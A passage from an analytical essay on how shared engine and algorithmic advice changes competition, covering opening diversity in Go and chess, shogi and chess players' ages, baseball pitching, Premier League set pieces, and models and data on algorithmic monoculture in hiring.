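The start date of 2008 also casts doubt on the idea that engines caused the whole rise. Cerioli and colleagues connect that date with early programs such as Crazy Stone, but these were much weaker than professionals. Choi and colleagues put Crazy Stone's rating in 2015 just below 2,000, when the best humans were around 3,800, and found no improvement in professional moves after its release that year. Weaker versions seem unlikely to have taught professionals anything seven years earlier. The date is also only approximate, because there are so few games in each period.

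### Narrowing that began before AI

Bret Beheim's *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI* covers the longest period, with 118,348 games from 1600 to 2024, none of which involved a program. Beheim classified each game by its first two moves, one by each player, because these largely determine which family of openings follows. The games contain only 256 distinct pairs, and the eight most common account for 90% of games. The effective number of pairs over the whole period is 11.1.

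Diversity, measured by the effective number, was high in the early 1980s and then fell. Around 1985 one pair of first moves became very popular and displaced many rarer ones. Diversity hit a low in 1996 and its lowest point in 2012, four years before AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, so the programs can't have caused that decline. When they arrived, it rose moderately.

The difference between one year's openings and the next spiked in 2018 and then returned to its earlier level. Beheim calls the disruption modest and short-lived, which it was by historical standards. Japanese players in the early 1930s tried a wave of radically new openings, most of which had vanished by the 1990s. AI programs brought back a few rare branches but added no new family of openings. AI may have changed little at this level because it mostly chose openings that players already used. Later programs learned Go without any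 human games and still arrived at many of the same openings.

The return to normal after 2018 doesn't mean the programs' influence wore off, because divergence also falls when everyone settles on the new openings, as in year 3 of the example. The first two moves are also a coarse measure. A player could open in the same two corners as in 2010 and then play a corner sequence that nobody used before 2017. In Beheim's own data, the number of common continuations in the most popular family grew greatly between 1992 and 2015 and shrank again after the programs appeared, which is a sign that play changed after the first two moves.

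He attributes the earlier decline to the network of players. He linked players who had met in a match and used an algorithm to find communities among them. From the 1970s and 1980s onwards, many small groups of professionals gave way to a few large ones as diversity fell. Diversity peaked when there were about half as many players as today. Small groups with some contact can each develop their own ideas and sometimes exchange them. In a tightly connected field, everybody quickly hears which idea is supposed to be best and drops the rest.

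A single trusted human advisor can also make players converge, at least on one move. In 1996 Go Seigen, one of the strongest Go players of the twentieth century, criticized a particular eighth move in a popular opening. The move had been spreading and had a respectable record of wins, but it vanished from professional play shortly afterwards.

The network explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is a correlation over a few decades in which the number of players, the speed of communication and the size of game databases all grew together. *Collective creativity in hybrid societies* (2026) sensibly concludes from it that anyone who blames AI for convergence has to separate the program's effect from that of the channels through which players got it. The timing helps with this for the corner sequences, because the internet and the large communities had been in place for years while concentration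 stayed flat, and it jumped only when the programs came out. Even so, a free program would probably have spread more slowly, and changed play less abruptly, among the isolated groups of the 1960s.

### Amateur chess players and engine feedback

Chess offers evidence about who uses an engine, which the Go studies lack. Riedl and Bogert (2024), in *Who Benefits from AI?*, studied Lichess, a free online platform where any player can have the engine Stockfish grade every move of a finished game. Lichess records whether a game was analysed but not who requested the analysis, so Riedl and Bogert used games against bots, where it was almost certainly the human player. They had 403,010 games by 52,251 people, mostly ordinary players.

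They grouped the players by how much engine feedback they had received and measured the diversity of each group's openings as one minus the Gini coefficient. Groups with more feedback tended to use a narrower range of openings, with a correlation of −0.59 between feedback and diversity. This alone is weak evidence that feedback narrows play, because keen players both analyse more games and specialize more. Groups with a lot of feedback are also much smaller, which can itself reduce the range of openings.

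The second test avoids some of these problems. Lichess released 42 major updates between late 2020 and mid-2023. Riedl and Bogert counted 24 as related to the engine, because their release notes mentioned "analysis", and the other 18 as unrelated. They compared the diversity of openings across the platform in the 15 days before and after each update, and did the same for 100 dates with no update. Most players don't know when an update is coming, so they are unlikely to change their habits in advance.

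| Event | Change in opening diversity, 15-day windows | 30-day windows |
|---|---|---|
| Update related to the engine | −0.14 | −0.27 |
| Unrelated update | +0.19 | +0.17 |
| Date with no update | −0.06 | −0.04 |

The figures are in standard deviations of daily diversity. Those for dates with no update are statistically indistinguishable from zero. Engine-related updates reduced diversity, and the other updates increased it. Riedl and Bogert attribute the increase to better puzzles and training tools that show players a wider range of positions.

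The result is fairly weak evidence of a causal effect. The fall in the shorter windows is only just significant at the usual 5% level (p = 0.043). There were 42 updates in about 920 days, or one every 22 days on average, so the windows around different updates overlap a lot, especially the 30-day windows. A word in the release notes is also only a rough guide to whether an update led people to use the engine more.

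Individual players narrowed their choices too. The more feedback a player had received, the more likely they were to repeat an opening from their previous five games, and this effect was stronger among better players. This matches the pattern in Go, where the top professionals converged most, although the two groups of players are very different.

Riedl and Bogert's other main result is about the gap between strong and weak players. People asked for feedback on 21% of the games they won but only 11% of those they lost, although losses are more useful to study. Players tended to play better after feedback on losses and worse after feedback on wins, and better players were more willing to look at their losses. After allowing for motivation, they found no average effect of feedback on the accuracy of moves, so people who improved would apparently have improved anyway.

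Without that allowance, each analysed game was associated with an accuracy gain of 0.037 points for the stronger half of players and 0.021 for the weaker half, on a scale of 0 to 100. Twenty analysed games would therefore widen the gap by only 0.3 points, whereas accuracy typically varies by 6.5 points from game to game. By contrast, Choi and colleagues found that among Go professionals, weaker players gained slightly more than the best.

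Together, the two findings mean that an engine can narrow what amateurs play without making them better. Professional Go players' moves also became less varied, but the players improved at the same time. The difference may be that professionals study seriously with or without an engine, while an amateur can click through the analysis of a game he has won and learn nothing.

### What players think has happened to style

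Frisoni, Molfetta and colleagues (2026), in *Mixture of Masters*, asked 50 people about playing style in chess and how engines influence it. Most were at a university tournament in Bologna in September 2025, with teams from ten countries, and the rest were arbiters, chess-club members and other experts. The paper presents the results as support for many professionals' worry that engines are making play more uniform. Yet 80% of respondents agreed that professionals can be recognized by their moves alone.

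Both views can be true if people see style mainly in what happens after the opening. When asked what makes a player recognizable, 88% of respondents chose a tendency to attack or defend, 68% chose attitude to risk, and 60% chose preferred openings. Players can therefore share most of their openings with rivals and still have distinct styles.

The survey is small, and its 80% figure reflects the opinions of 40 people. They were strong players, but few of them make a living playing well-prepared grandmasters, and people who attend a tournament may care more about style than those who don't. There is firmer evidence that individual habits survive. Frisoni and colleagues cite research in which a program identified players from their moves with high accuracy, even without seeing the openings. But that result came from large groups of amateurs, and the styles of the best grandmasters overlap much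 more.

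## What do competitors compete on once the advice is common?

Two Go professionals can open with the same corner sequence, and one of them still wins. In games and sports with good records, the difference between competitors who share the same advice has come from having the time and youth to absorb it, carrying it out better, finding parts of the game that analysts had neglected, or deliberately departing from the advice.

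Suppose a competitor's results depend on tactics, execution and luck, which vary independently across the field with standard deviations of 3, 4 and 5 points. Their variances are 9, 16 and 25, so execution accounts for 16/50, or 32%, of the variance in results. If common advice removes all differences in tactics, the total variance falls to 41 and execution's share rises to 39%. Results are then closer together, but execution matters more in deciding who wins. This assumes that everyone absorbs the advice equally well, which is doubtful in shogi.

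### Age and ability in shogi

Shogi is a Japanese relative of chess in which players can return captured pieces to the board as their own. Programs began beating professionals in 2013, and professionals then started training with the programs, though they can't consult them during a game. *AI, ageing and brain-work productivity* (Yamamura and Hayashi, 2024) analyses 88,788 professional games from 1968 to 2019, divided into a period when players learned from books, a period of searchable game databases from 1990, and an AI period from 2013.

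The age at which a player turned professional serves as a stand-in for innate ability. Only four people a year get through the training league, which members have to leave at 26, and every holder of the Meijin title, one of the two most prestigious, turned professional as a teenager. Early coaching would also lower that age, so it doesn't measure talent alone.

Their regressions estimate how the first player's chance of winning changes with each factor when the others stay the same. The other factors include both players' ratings, their league classes and the importance of the game. The table gives the change in percentage points.

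| | 1968–1989 | 1990–2012 | 2013–2019 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First player is a year older | −0.4 | −0.6 | −0.7 |
| Opponent is a year older | +0.3 | +0.6 | +0.5 |
| First player turned professional a year later | −0.5 | −0.4 | −0.05 |
| Opponent turned professional a year later | +0.3 | +0.3 | +0.3 |

Yamamura and Hayashi conclude that AI made innate ability matter less and made players decline faster with age, but the table supports only a weaker version of this. The first move is assigned at random, so the effect of an opponent's debut age should mirror the effect of the player's own, but only one of the two shrank, from 0.4 points to 0.05. Their average fell from about 0.4 to 0.2. The AI period also has only 12,499 games, too few to rule out luck as the cause of the larger drop. The penalty for age grew mostly between the first two periods, before the programs were useful to professionals,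 so searchable game records probably did more than AI to favour the young.

The regressions hold ratings constant, so they also leave out any difference in ability that the ratings already reflect. The raw winning percentages include such differences, and the gap in those percentages between early and late debutants was also smaller after 2013 than before.

Meanwhile, the field seems to have split into two groups. Ratings used to cluster around a single peak, but in 2013–2019 a small second group appeared just above 1,800, separate from the main one at 1,600, and in 2018–2019 there were two distinct peaks. On the usual scale, a player rated 200 points above an opponent should win about three games in four. Yamamura and Hayashi suggest that the upper group is made up of players who use AI well. But their data don't record who used it, and in a small profession a few strong players with many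 games could produce the second peak.

Players' accounts of their work make the explanation plausible. Akira Watanabe, a multiple title holder, said that a standard line once took around ten years to establish and now takes a day. He stopped resting at weekends around 2018, when he began serious research with AI, and he expects to stop competing at about 45. If everyone has the same program, players who can spend more hours with it have an advantage, and those are probably the younger ones.

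Exceptional ability still matters at the very top. Sota Fujii turned professional in 2016 at fourteen, the youngest ever, and in October 2023 he held all eight major shogi titles at once, although his rivals could also train with strong programs.

### Chess players and their machines

In chess, too, the young benefited first. Bilalić and colleagues found that juniors, the twenty best players under 20 in each year, improved suddenly around 1999. During the 2000s, juniors closed much of the gap to the best players of any age. Judit Polgár became the youngest grandmaster in 1991 at fifteen years and four months, and by 2002 the record was twelve years and seven months. Strong engines, cheap computers and the internet all arrived at about the same time, so the juniors' improvement can't be credited to engines alone.

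The best chess players over 65 made better moves from the mid-2010s, whereas older shogi players declined. The apparent improvement in chess could be due to more reliable data, since few of the best seniors played much in the early years. Better moves also may not have led to more wins, because their opponents were improving too.

Chess computers helped ordinary tournament players long before engines could help the elite. Gaessler and Piezunka (2023), in *Training with AI*, compared players in Western Europe, where shops sold the machines from 1977, with players in the Soviet Union, who could hardly get them before 1989. Their data cover about 20,000 players and 500,000 tournament games from 1970 to 2000. The two groups followed similar trends before 1977. Western players then pulled ahead, but their lead disappeared once both groups had access.

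The average gain was about 11 rating points, enough to raise a player's expected score against a previously equal opponent from 50% to about 51.6%. That average includes everyone in the region, whether or not they owned a computer, so the gain for users was probably larger. Only players weaker than the best machine on sale benefited. The effect was about a quarter smaller in places with one standard deviation more local chess events. Players with few strong opponents nearby had been at a disadvantage, and the computer gave them an opponent to practice against.

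Gaessler and Piezunka say that the machines narrowed differences in skill, but their evidence shows only that the differences grew more slowly. Among players active throughout the 1980s, ratings spread further apart in both Western Europe and the Soviet Union, but less so in Western Europe.

Players with access to computers were less likely than players without it to turn an opponent's blunder into a win. Gaessler and Piezunka argue that computers don't make the careless mistakes that people do, so players who trained with them got less practice at punishing such mistakes. Another possibility is that better-trained players were already winning more of these games, so a blunder added less to their chances. If Gaessler and Piezunka are right, a player whose rivals all train with machines can gain an edge by practising against people.

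### Making baseball players better

In baseball, the shared advice was about which players to buy. Once clubs knew what a walk was worth, they had less to gain from looking for undervalued hitters. Some clubs looked instead for ways to improve the players they already had. *The MVP Machine* (2019), by the journalists Ben Lindbergh and Travis Sawchik, describes how they did it. Radar measures the speed, spin and movement of every pitch, and high-speed cameras film the ball leaving the pitcher's fingers. A pitcher can change his grip, throw, and see at once how the change affected the pitch.

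The Houston Astros were the best-known early users. They traded for Gerrit Cole of the Pittsburgh Pirates in January 2018 and had him throw his sinker, a fastball that drops, less often and his other pitches more often.

| Season | Club | Strikeouts per nine innings | Earned runs allowed per nine innings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | Pittsburgh | 8.7 | 4.26 |
| 2018 | Houston | 12.4 | 2.88 |
| 2019 | Houston | 13.8 | 2.50 |

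The fall in earned runs is partly a return to form, since Cole had allowed only 2.60 per nine innings in 2015. The strikeouts are better evidence of improvement, because he had never averaged more than one per inning in five seasons at Pittsburgh. But he was the first player chosen in the 2011 draft, and most pitchers don't have that much unused ability for better advice to bring out.

Improving a player can pay better than finding an underpriced one, because his club keeps the benefit until he becomes a free agent. Houston paid Cole $6.75 million in 2018 and $13.5 million in 2019. The New York Yankees then signed him for $324 million over nine years, or $36 million a year. The market eventually priced his improvement correctly, but only after Houston had benefited from it for two seasons.

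Rivals could buy the same cameras and hire the people who knew how to use them. Mike Elias, Houston's assistant general manager, left in November 2018 to run the Baltimore Orioles. The average team's pitchers struck out 6.8 batters a game in 2008 and 8.8 in 2019. Some of that rise came from hitters who accepted more strikeouts to hit more home runs, and some of the increase in spin on pitches came from sticky substances that the league cracked down on in 2021. Pitchers throughout the league were also throwing harder, which led to some injuries. Clubs still differ in how well they teach, which is harder to copy than a formula or a camera.

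### Set pieces in football

A set piece is a restart with a stationary ball, such as a corner or free kick. Coaches usually treat long throw-ins near the goal the same way, because players can rehearse them too. Clubs in the Premier League, England's top division, develop their own routines with specialist coaches, so they don't share a single advisor. But they can watch each other's routines on film and hire each other's specialists.

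Long throws were a small, neglected area. According to the Premier League's *Season trends*, the league's teams scored 3 goals from throw-ins in 2020–21, between 7 and 9 in each of the next three seasons, and 20 in 2024–25, six of them by Brentford. A year later long throws were common across the league, and *The corner kick in 2026* (Caley, 2026) attributes that season's surge in set-piece goals entirely to long throws and new tactics at corners.

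In the new corner tactic, attackers crowd the goalkeeper so that he can't reach the ball. Arsenal used it best, scoring a record 19 goals from corners in 2025–26 and winning their first title in 22 years. The share of Premier League goals that came from corners rose and then fell sharply.

| Season | Share of goals from corners |
|---|---|
| 2023–24 | about 14% |
| 2024–25 | about 12% |
| 2025–26 | 18% |
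| 2026–27, first 50 matches | 9.9% |

The last two figures come from Ghanamma's *How the Premier League killed Arsenal’s set-piece threat* (2026), which calls the 18% by far the highest in the league's history. The share of goals from open play fell to 65% that season, after eight seasons at around 70 to 73%.

Rivals copied the corners more slowly than the throws. Arsenal scored more set-piece goals than any other club for three seasons in a row, and it took until the third for almost every club to benefit, The Athletic reported. By then teams were curling 70% of corners in towards the goal, into a crowd of players. Chelsea paid the release clause to hire Aston Villa's set-piece coach, Austin MacPhee.

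Copying made the advantage from corners less decisive, though not worthless. Tottenham scored 18 goals from corners in 2025–26, one fewer than Arsenal, and barely avoided relegation. A team could copy this part of the champions' game and still lose most of its matches if it was poor at everything else.

The tactic also spread less between countries than within England. Partway through 2025–26, set pieces produced 27% of goals in the Premier League, 22% in Germany's Bundesliga and 17% in France's Ligue 1, according to Adomonline's *How can football’s lawmakers fix the corner chaos?*. Coaches in France can also watch Arsenal, but the same routine was probably more effective in England, partly because referees there let players hold and block more.

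Referees became stricter in 2026–27, and Arsenal scored no set-piece goals except a penalty in their first five league matches. Much of the fall in goals from corners is probably luck. Caley found that after ten rounds, goals from corners were down about 40%, but expected goals from corners, an estimate of how many an average team would score from the same shots, were down only about 10%. The 9.9% in the table is 14 goals out of 141, and the 2024–25 rate would have produced about 17.

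Arsenal's edge had been partly luck as well. In 2025–26 they scored about five more set-piece goals than the quality of their chances predicted. Their chances also got worse, and they fell from first to ninth in the league for expected goals from set pieces, with two of their main defenders missing matches. Neglected areas seem to offer an edge for a season or two before rivals, defenders and referees respond.

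### Surprise in chess

Chess players can look for neglected moves in the opening too, though a prepared trick now works only about once. A strong player may still choose a line the engine rates slightly lower, hoping the opponent hasn't studied it.

Suppose a chess engine's preferred opening gives a player an expected score of 50%. A sideline gives him 48% if his opponent has prepared for it and 54% if not, because an unprepared opponent makes more mistakes. If q is the probability that the opponent has prepared, the sideline's expected score is (54 − 6q)%, which is better than the preferred opening's when q is below two thirds. Once he has played the sideline, opponents can prepare for it, so his advantage depends on having another one ready, and on the memory and helpers needed to prepare it.

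Ding Liren took this approach in the 2023 world championship match against Ian Nepomniachtchi. In the second game he pushed an edge pawn one square on his fourth move, which top players almost never do in that position. Nepomniachtchi found good replies and won. In the sixth game Ding tried the London System, a quiet opening that avoids the most heavily analysed lines, and won. He won the title in the tie-break. Two games can't show that surprise helps on average, but the first shows that a good enough opponent can work out the right replies himself.

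Magnus Carlsen, the previous champion, went 125 games without losing between July 2018 and October 2020, winning 42 of them. Bilalić and colleagues describe how he began giving up pieces for long-term activity, a style he attributed to the program AlphaZero. By their engine-based measures he played very well in those years, but less well than in 2012–2013, when his results were less remarkable. This may be partly because such measures count a deliberately second-best move as an error even when it confuses the opponent and wins the game. If many elite players now choose such moves, this could also help explain why their accuracy did not visibly improve with neural-network engines. Bilalić and colleagues offer other explanations, including faster games and disruption from the pandemic.

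### Whether common advice levels the field

Advice tends to help weaker competitors most when it supplies something they lacked. Chess computers gave players a good opponent when they had none nearby, and Go programs helped weaker professionals slightly more than the best ones. But using advice well can take time, talent or staff, and competitors who already have these then gain more. Among online chess amateurs, the stronger players were more willing to study their losses. In baseball, richer clubs eventually employed more analysts than poorer ones. Clubs also keep their measurements of players' bodies and movements private, whereas the game records that made walks easy to value were public.

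The ability that matters can also change. *Artificial intelligence and the changing sources of competitive advantage* (Krakowski, Luger and Raisch, 2023) compared the same people's results in ordinary chess, in "centaur" tournaments, where players may consult an engine during the game, and in tournaments between engines. It found that adopting engines made traditional chess skill obsolete as a source of advantage, while differences in how well people worked with the machines persisted. Shogi and ordinary chess still reward what a player can remember and calculate alone because they forbid such help during play, but most businesses have no such rule.

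League standings are a direct test of whether a field has become more equal. In Major League Baseball, the standard deviation of teams' wins measures how far a typical team finishes from the average of 81. If every game were a coin toss, the standard deviation would be about 6.4 wins, so any excess reflects real differences between teams.

| Season | Standard deviation of wins | Most and fewest wins |
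|---|---|---|
| 2003 | 13.1 | 101 and 43 |
| 2014 | 9.4 | 98 and 64 |
| 2019 | 15.6 | 107 and 47 |
| 2025 | 11.5 | 97 and 43 |

Teams' records were closer together in 2014 than in 2003, the year *Moneyball* came out, as one would expect if a shared method had evened them out. But by 2019, when every club had analysts, they were further apart than in 2003. Houston led the league with 107 wins that year, probably in part because it was good at developing pitchers. However, several clubs at the bottom were trading away good players to rebuild with cheap young ones, and that alone can widen the gap. Four seasons are also too few to establish a trend, since one terrible team can noticeably change the spread. Still, the standings are hard to reconcile with the idea that rivals who share a method must end up equal.

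## Can better advice for each competitor leave the field worse off?

Clubs in a league share a fixed number of wins, but the firms in a labour market can all end up with better workers or all with worse ones. They can do worse even if each of them has switched to better advice, because a shared ranking replaces several assessments of each candidate with one.

### Two firms and one ranking

The basic case comes from a model by Kleinberg and Raghavan in which two firms each hire one person from the same pool. Each candidate has a true value that is the same for both firms, but neither can see it. A firm can use a private ranking by its own recruiter or buy one from a single supplier, which gives every buyer the same ranking. Both kinds of ranking contain errors, but the supplier's is more accurate. The firms hire in random order, each taking the highest person on its list who is still available.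 The combined outcome is the total value of the two people hired.

Suppose there are three candidates, one strong and two worth nothing to either firm. The table shows the chance that each kind of ranking puts the strong candidate first, second or third.

| | Ranked first | Ranked second | Ranked last |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firm's own ranking | 50% | 30% | 20% |
| Shared ranking | 60% | 20% | 20% |

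The shared ranking is better because it puts the strong candidate first more often and last no more often. If both firms use it, together they hire its top two candidates, so they miss the strong candidate only when the ranking puts her last, which happens 20% of the time.

If each firm uses its own independent ranking, the firm that hires first misses her 50% of the time and takes one of the weak candidates. The other firm then chooses between her and the remaining weak candidate. It picks her if its ranking puts her first (50%) or second behind the person already hired (half of 30%), for a total of 65%. So both firms miss her only 0.5 × 0.35 = 17.5% of the time.

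The next table gives a firm's chance of hiring the strong candidate, averaged over the random order.

| | Rival uses its own ranking | Rival uses the shared ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Firm uses its own ranking | 41.25% | 38% |
| Firm uses the shared ranking | 47.5% | 40% |

A firm does better with the shared ranking whatever its rival does, so both adopt it, and each ends up with a 40% chance instead of 41.25%. If one firm went back to its own ranking, its chance would drop to 38%, so this is an equilibrium. Kleinberg and Raghavan compare it to Braess's paradox, in which opening a new road can make every driver's journey longer.

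The best total in the example is 85.5%, when one firm uses the shared ranking and the other its own. That arrangement doesn't last, because the firm with its own ranking would rather switch to the shared one.

The loss occurs only if the shared ranking is better than a recruiter's by enough that both firms adopt it, but not by enough that both gain. If it put the strong candidate last less than 17.5% of the time, both firms would gain by adopting it. If it were barely better than a recruiter, with the strong candidate first 52% of the time and second 28%, a firm whose rival used it would have a 40.6% chance of hiring the strong candidate with its own ranking and 40% with the shared one, so they wouldn't both adopt it. Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that, under two conditions, there is always a level of accuracy in between at which both firms adopt the shared ranking and both lose.

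One condition is that the firm hiring later gets a better person, on average, if the firm before it used a less accurate ranking. The other is that when two independent, equally accurate rankings disagree about who is best, the top choice on each is worth more, on average, than the second choice on the same list. Kleinberg and Raghavan illustrate the second condition with a committee that has to hire two people. It can hire the top two names from one meeting, or hire the top name and meet again the next day to rank everyone else afresh. If the condition holds, meeting again gives a better second hire on average.

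Whether the conditions hold depends on the kind of errors in the rankings. In the Plackett–Luce model, a standard model of ranking, the next name on the old list is exactly as good as the top name on a new one, so sharing a ranking does no harm. With fifteen candidates and errors that are occasionally very large, a firm can do better by using the same ranking as its rival.

The losses that Kleinberg and Raghavan calculate are also small. In an example with three candidates, the total is about 4% lower than if both firms had used their own recruiters. The average candidate there is worth nothing after wages, so the total is small and even a modest loss is a fairly large percentage of it. With three firms and four candidates, each firm gets 0.551 instead of 0.552.

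### More firms, more opinions

In the hiring example from Ballestero and colleagues, 73% of the two firms' hires are highly productive if their AI agents read different documents, and 69% if the agents read the same ones. The difference comes from the score each agent gives every applicant, which is 1 for a highly productive applicant and 0 for anyone else, plus a random error with a standard deviation of 1.

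If both agents read the CVs, each applicant gets the same score from both. The firms hire everyone who scores above 0.5, which includes 69% of highly productive applicants. If one agent reads the letters instead, each applicant gets two chances, so the firms can raise the cutoff to about 1.05 and still fill their places. A highly productive applicant misses that cutoff 52% of the time at each firm but only 27% of the time at both, so the firms hire 73% of them. They hire only 27% of less productive applicants.

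The same arithmetic works for more than two firms. The table shows the share of hires who are highly productive if every firm that makes its own reading has an independent error of the same size, and the firms together still have places for half of the applicants.

| Number of firms | All use the same reading | Each uses its own reading | All use the average of every reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 69% | 73% | 76% |
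| 10 | 69% | 81% | 94% |
| 100 | 69% | 88% | almost 100% |

In *Monoculture in Matching Markets*, Peng and Garg (2024) prove the general version of the middle column. When firms evaluate applicants separately, the market comes to hire almost exactly the best applicants as the number of firms grows, even though each firm's evaluation is still unreliable. A good applicant whom one firm underrates will probably impress another. When firms share an evaluation, adding more of them makes no difference, because they all underrate the same people.

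Applicants, on average, do better than firms when all firms use the same evaluation. The same number of applicants find work either way, but under a shared evaluation anyone who qualifies at one firm qualifies at all of them, and can therefore take the job they like best. With separate evaluations, an applicant may qualify only at a fourth or fifth choice. Strong applicants with an unlucky score do worse under a shared evaluation, because they would have found a job if each firm had judged them separately.

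Separate evaluations also reward people who send many applications, since each one is another chance of a lucky score. Peng and Garg note that in American college admissions, students who sent fifteen or more applications were 2.5 times as likely to have attended a private high school. A shared evaluation removes the advantage of sending more applications, because they don't improve the score.

Peng and Garg tested their predictions with census data, using simple models that predict whether a person's income is above a threshold. Five simulated firms, each with 1,000 places, ranked 13,593 people from Texas. In 47 of 50 trials, the firms chose more accurately when each used a different model than when they all shared any one of the five. In California this happened in only 19 of 50 trials, although using different models beat the average shared model in 44.

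The weaker California result may be due to the kind of errors the models made. The theorem assumes that very large errors are rare. If they are common, firms that evaluate applicants separately mostly hire people whom one of them has greatly overrated, and their advantage disappears. Peng and Garg cite their own later work showing that in such a market a large number of firms would end up hiring at random.

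The right-hand column of the table shows what firms could gain from the single pooled algorithm that Hedden and Raghavan describe. In their simulations, a shared system that pools information matches or beats separate ones, whether firms hire in turn or all at once. So in these models, sharing does harm only because firms that share one assessment usually stop paying for the others, and the information in those is lost. To reach the 94% in the table, a supplier would have to collect ten independent assessments of each applicant, and it has little reason to do so if its clients will buy a system that uses only one.

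### How bad it can get

*Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (Kleinberg, Sinanaj and Tardos, 2026) proves that in this kind of hiring, firms that each choose the advice that suits them best get, between them, at least half of what they could have got by coordinating. (This is Robert Kleinberg; Jon Kleinberg wrote the two-firm paper with Raghavan.) In technical terms, the price of anarchy, which is the best possible total divided by the total in the worst equilibrium, is at most two. The limit applies to any number of firms and any number of rankings, shared or private.

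The proof compares an equilibrium with the best arrangement, the choice of rankings that gives the highest total. When a firm's turn comes in the equilibrium, some of the people it hires in the best arrangement have already gone to other firms, and the rest are still available.

Suppose the people already hired account for at least half of the best total. Firms hired all of them in the equilibrium, so the equilibrium total is at least half of the best one. Now suppose the people still available account for more than half. Each firm could have switched, on its own, to the ranking it uses in the best arrangement and hired someone at least as good on average. The values of those switches would add up to more than half of the best total. No firm gains by switching in an equilibrium, so the firms must already be getting at least that much.

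This requires a ranking to be more likely to put any two candidates in the right order than in the wrong one. If a supplier's ranking is biased against some good candidates, the limit loosens, and with severe enough bias there is no limit. The proof also assumes that no candidate has negative value. Jon Kleinberg and Raghavan allow workers who cost more than they produce, and then construct cases in which a positive total turns negative.

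A guarantee of half of what the best arrangement would achieve is weak, but it is a worst case. In the example with one strong candidate, the firms reach 80% when the best arrangement gives 85.5%, or about 94% of it. Hedden and Raghavan likewise conclude that the harm is modest as long as firms can choose whether to adopt the shared system. The guarantee is relative to the best arrangement, which will itself be poor if all the available rankings are poor.

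Firms can also avoid some of the loss by thinking about what their rivals will do. *Strategic Hiring under Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) finds that the total can improve drastically when firms use a shared ranking strategically instead of going down the list. For example, a firm that expects to lose the top candidate to a rival could pursue someone lower down.

### Three million applicants and one supplier

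All of this is theory, and firms rarely let outsiders see their hiring data. But *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) uses records from one supplier, pymetrics, covering about 3.4 million people who sent 4.2 million applications to 156 employers between December 2018 and December 2022.

Applicants to these employers play twelve or sixteen short online games that measure traits such as attention to risk and speed of thought. For each employer, pymetrics trains a model on the results of at least fifty people already doing the job, and the model recommends or rejects each applicant. On average, the models reject 41.8% of applicants, and a person is unlikely to look at a rejected application. The games are mostly the same for every employer, and pymetrics reuses an applicant's results for 330 days. So the employers share a supplier and most of the raw data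 but usually have different models, although 42 models served more than one employer.

Among people who applied for four positions, 10% were rejected for all of them, compared with 4% of those who applied for ten. If each position independently rejected 41.8% of applicants, about 3% of people would be rejected for all four and about one in 6,000 for all ten. Bommasani and colleagues used a more careful benchmark, based on the actual rejection rates of the positions people applied for, and the rate of total rejection still exceeded it for every number of applications.

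For comparison, they analysed an earlier experiment in which researchers sent about 83,000 invented applications to 108 large American companies. The share of applicants whom every employer ignored was about what we would expect if employers had decided independently.

The comparison is weaker evidence than it seems, because the researchers made the invented applications about equally attractive, which gave employers little reason to agree on which ones to reject. Real applicants differ in how well they suit a job. Several employers would reject someone unsuited to office work even if each had its own recruiter, but under the independence benchmark those rejections count as evidence of a shared algorithm. People who get a job also stop applying, so those who reach ten applications probably include many who did badly in the earlier ones.

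To deal with the problem of who keeps applying, Bommasani and colleagues ran a simulation. They took a random sample of applicants and had pymetrics score 939 of them with each of 495 models. Everyone passed at least 52 models. For each person, they then drew models at random from the roughly 145 that similar applicants had faced. Applicants needed 25 applications to bring the chance of being rejected every time below 0.1%, compared with 10 if the decisions had been independent.

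The simulation is good evidence that the models agree with each other much more than they would by chance. But the data don't include how well anyone did at work, so the simulation can't distinguish agreement about real ability from a shared mistake. For the same reason, it can't test the two-firm model's prediction that employers hire worse people when they share a system than when they use separate ones.

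The records do show that a supplier's overall figures can hide problems with particular jobs. The models recommended 52.5% of Black applicants and 58.3% of white ones, a ratio of 0.90, which is above the 0.8 that American regulators use as a warning line. But when Bommasani and colleagues checked each position separately, about 11% of positions fell below that line for Black applicants by a statistically significant margin. Those positions received 26% of all applications from Black applicants.

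### Whether a sports draft fits the model

In the NFL draft, teams take turns choosing from one pool of college players, and the team with the worst record usually goes first. The teams start from similar information. Several pay for a joint scouting service called BLESTO, which gives them the same measurements, sprint times, character reports and grades, according to A to Z Sports' *The cautionary tale of NFS and BLESTO grades*. It has a rival, National, and NFL Draft Diamonds' *What is National and Blesto Scouting Services?* puts the cost of membership at over $100,000 a year plus the loan of at least one scout.

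This closely resembles two firms hiring in turn from a shared ranking, except that the order is known in advance, a case Kleinberg and Raghavan also studied. The team that picks first should use the most accurate ranking. For later teams, the best choice depends on the numbers. With five firms and six candidates, a slightly better shared ranking is worth using only for the firm that hires first, but a much better one is worth using for every firm.

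Teams behave roughly as the model suggests they should. They start from the joint grades and then evaluate the players again themselves. A team's own opinion is worth the most when its rivals rely on the joint grades, since a player whom the service underrates will still be there in a later round. East Idaho News' *Pro scouts make adjustments as they navigate the evolving college football world* gives an example from John Schneider, who runs the Seattle Seahawks' football operations and looks at how players handle the money they earn in college to judge how much they love the game.

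The model's result about the total doesn't apply well to the draft. Robert Kleinberg and colleagues point out that if there are as many jobs as candidates, the firms hire everyone and the total can't change. The NFL leaves many college players undrafted, but any team can sign them afterwards, so a player whom the common grades miss gets another chance. A shared error about a star mostly affects which team gets him. Teams also want their rivals to choose badly, while firms in the model don't care how their rivals choose. If shared grades led the whole league to overlook good players, the harm would fall on those players and on spectators.

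### When competitors gain and customers lose

Shared advice can also leave the competitors better off as a group, at somebody else's expense. Two petrol stations on the same road would both earn more if neither undercut the other, but each is tempted to cut its price.

Suppose two fuel stations each earn 10 cents a litre and sell 100 litres an hour, which is €10 an hour. The first cuts its price by a cent and takes 50 litres an hour from the second, so it earns 150 × 9 cents, or €13.50 an hour. Once the second matches the cut, both sell 100 litres again and earn €9 an hour. If the second takes four hours to react, the first earns €126 over a twelve-hour day instead of €120. If the second reacts at once, the first earns only €108, so it is better off leaving its price alone. Software that watches rivals and reacts within minutes can therefore keep prices high without any agreement between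 the owners.

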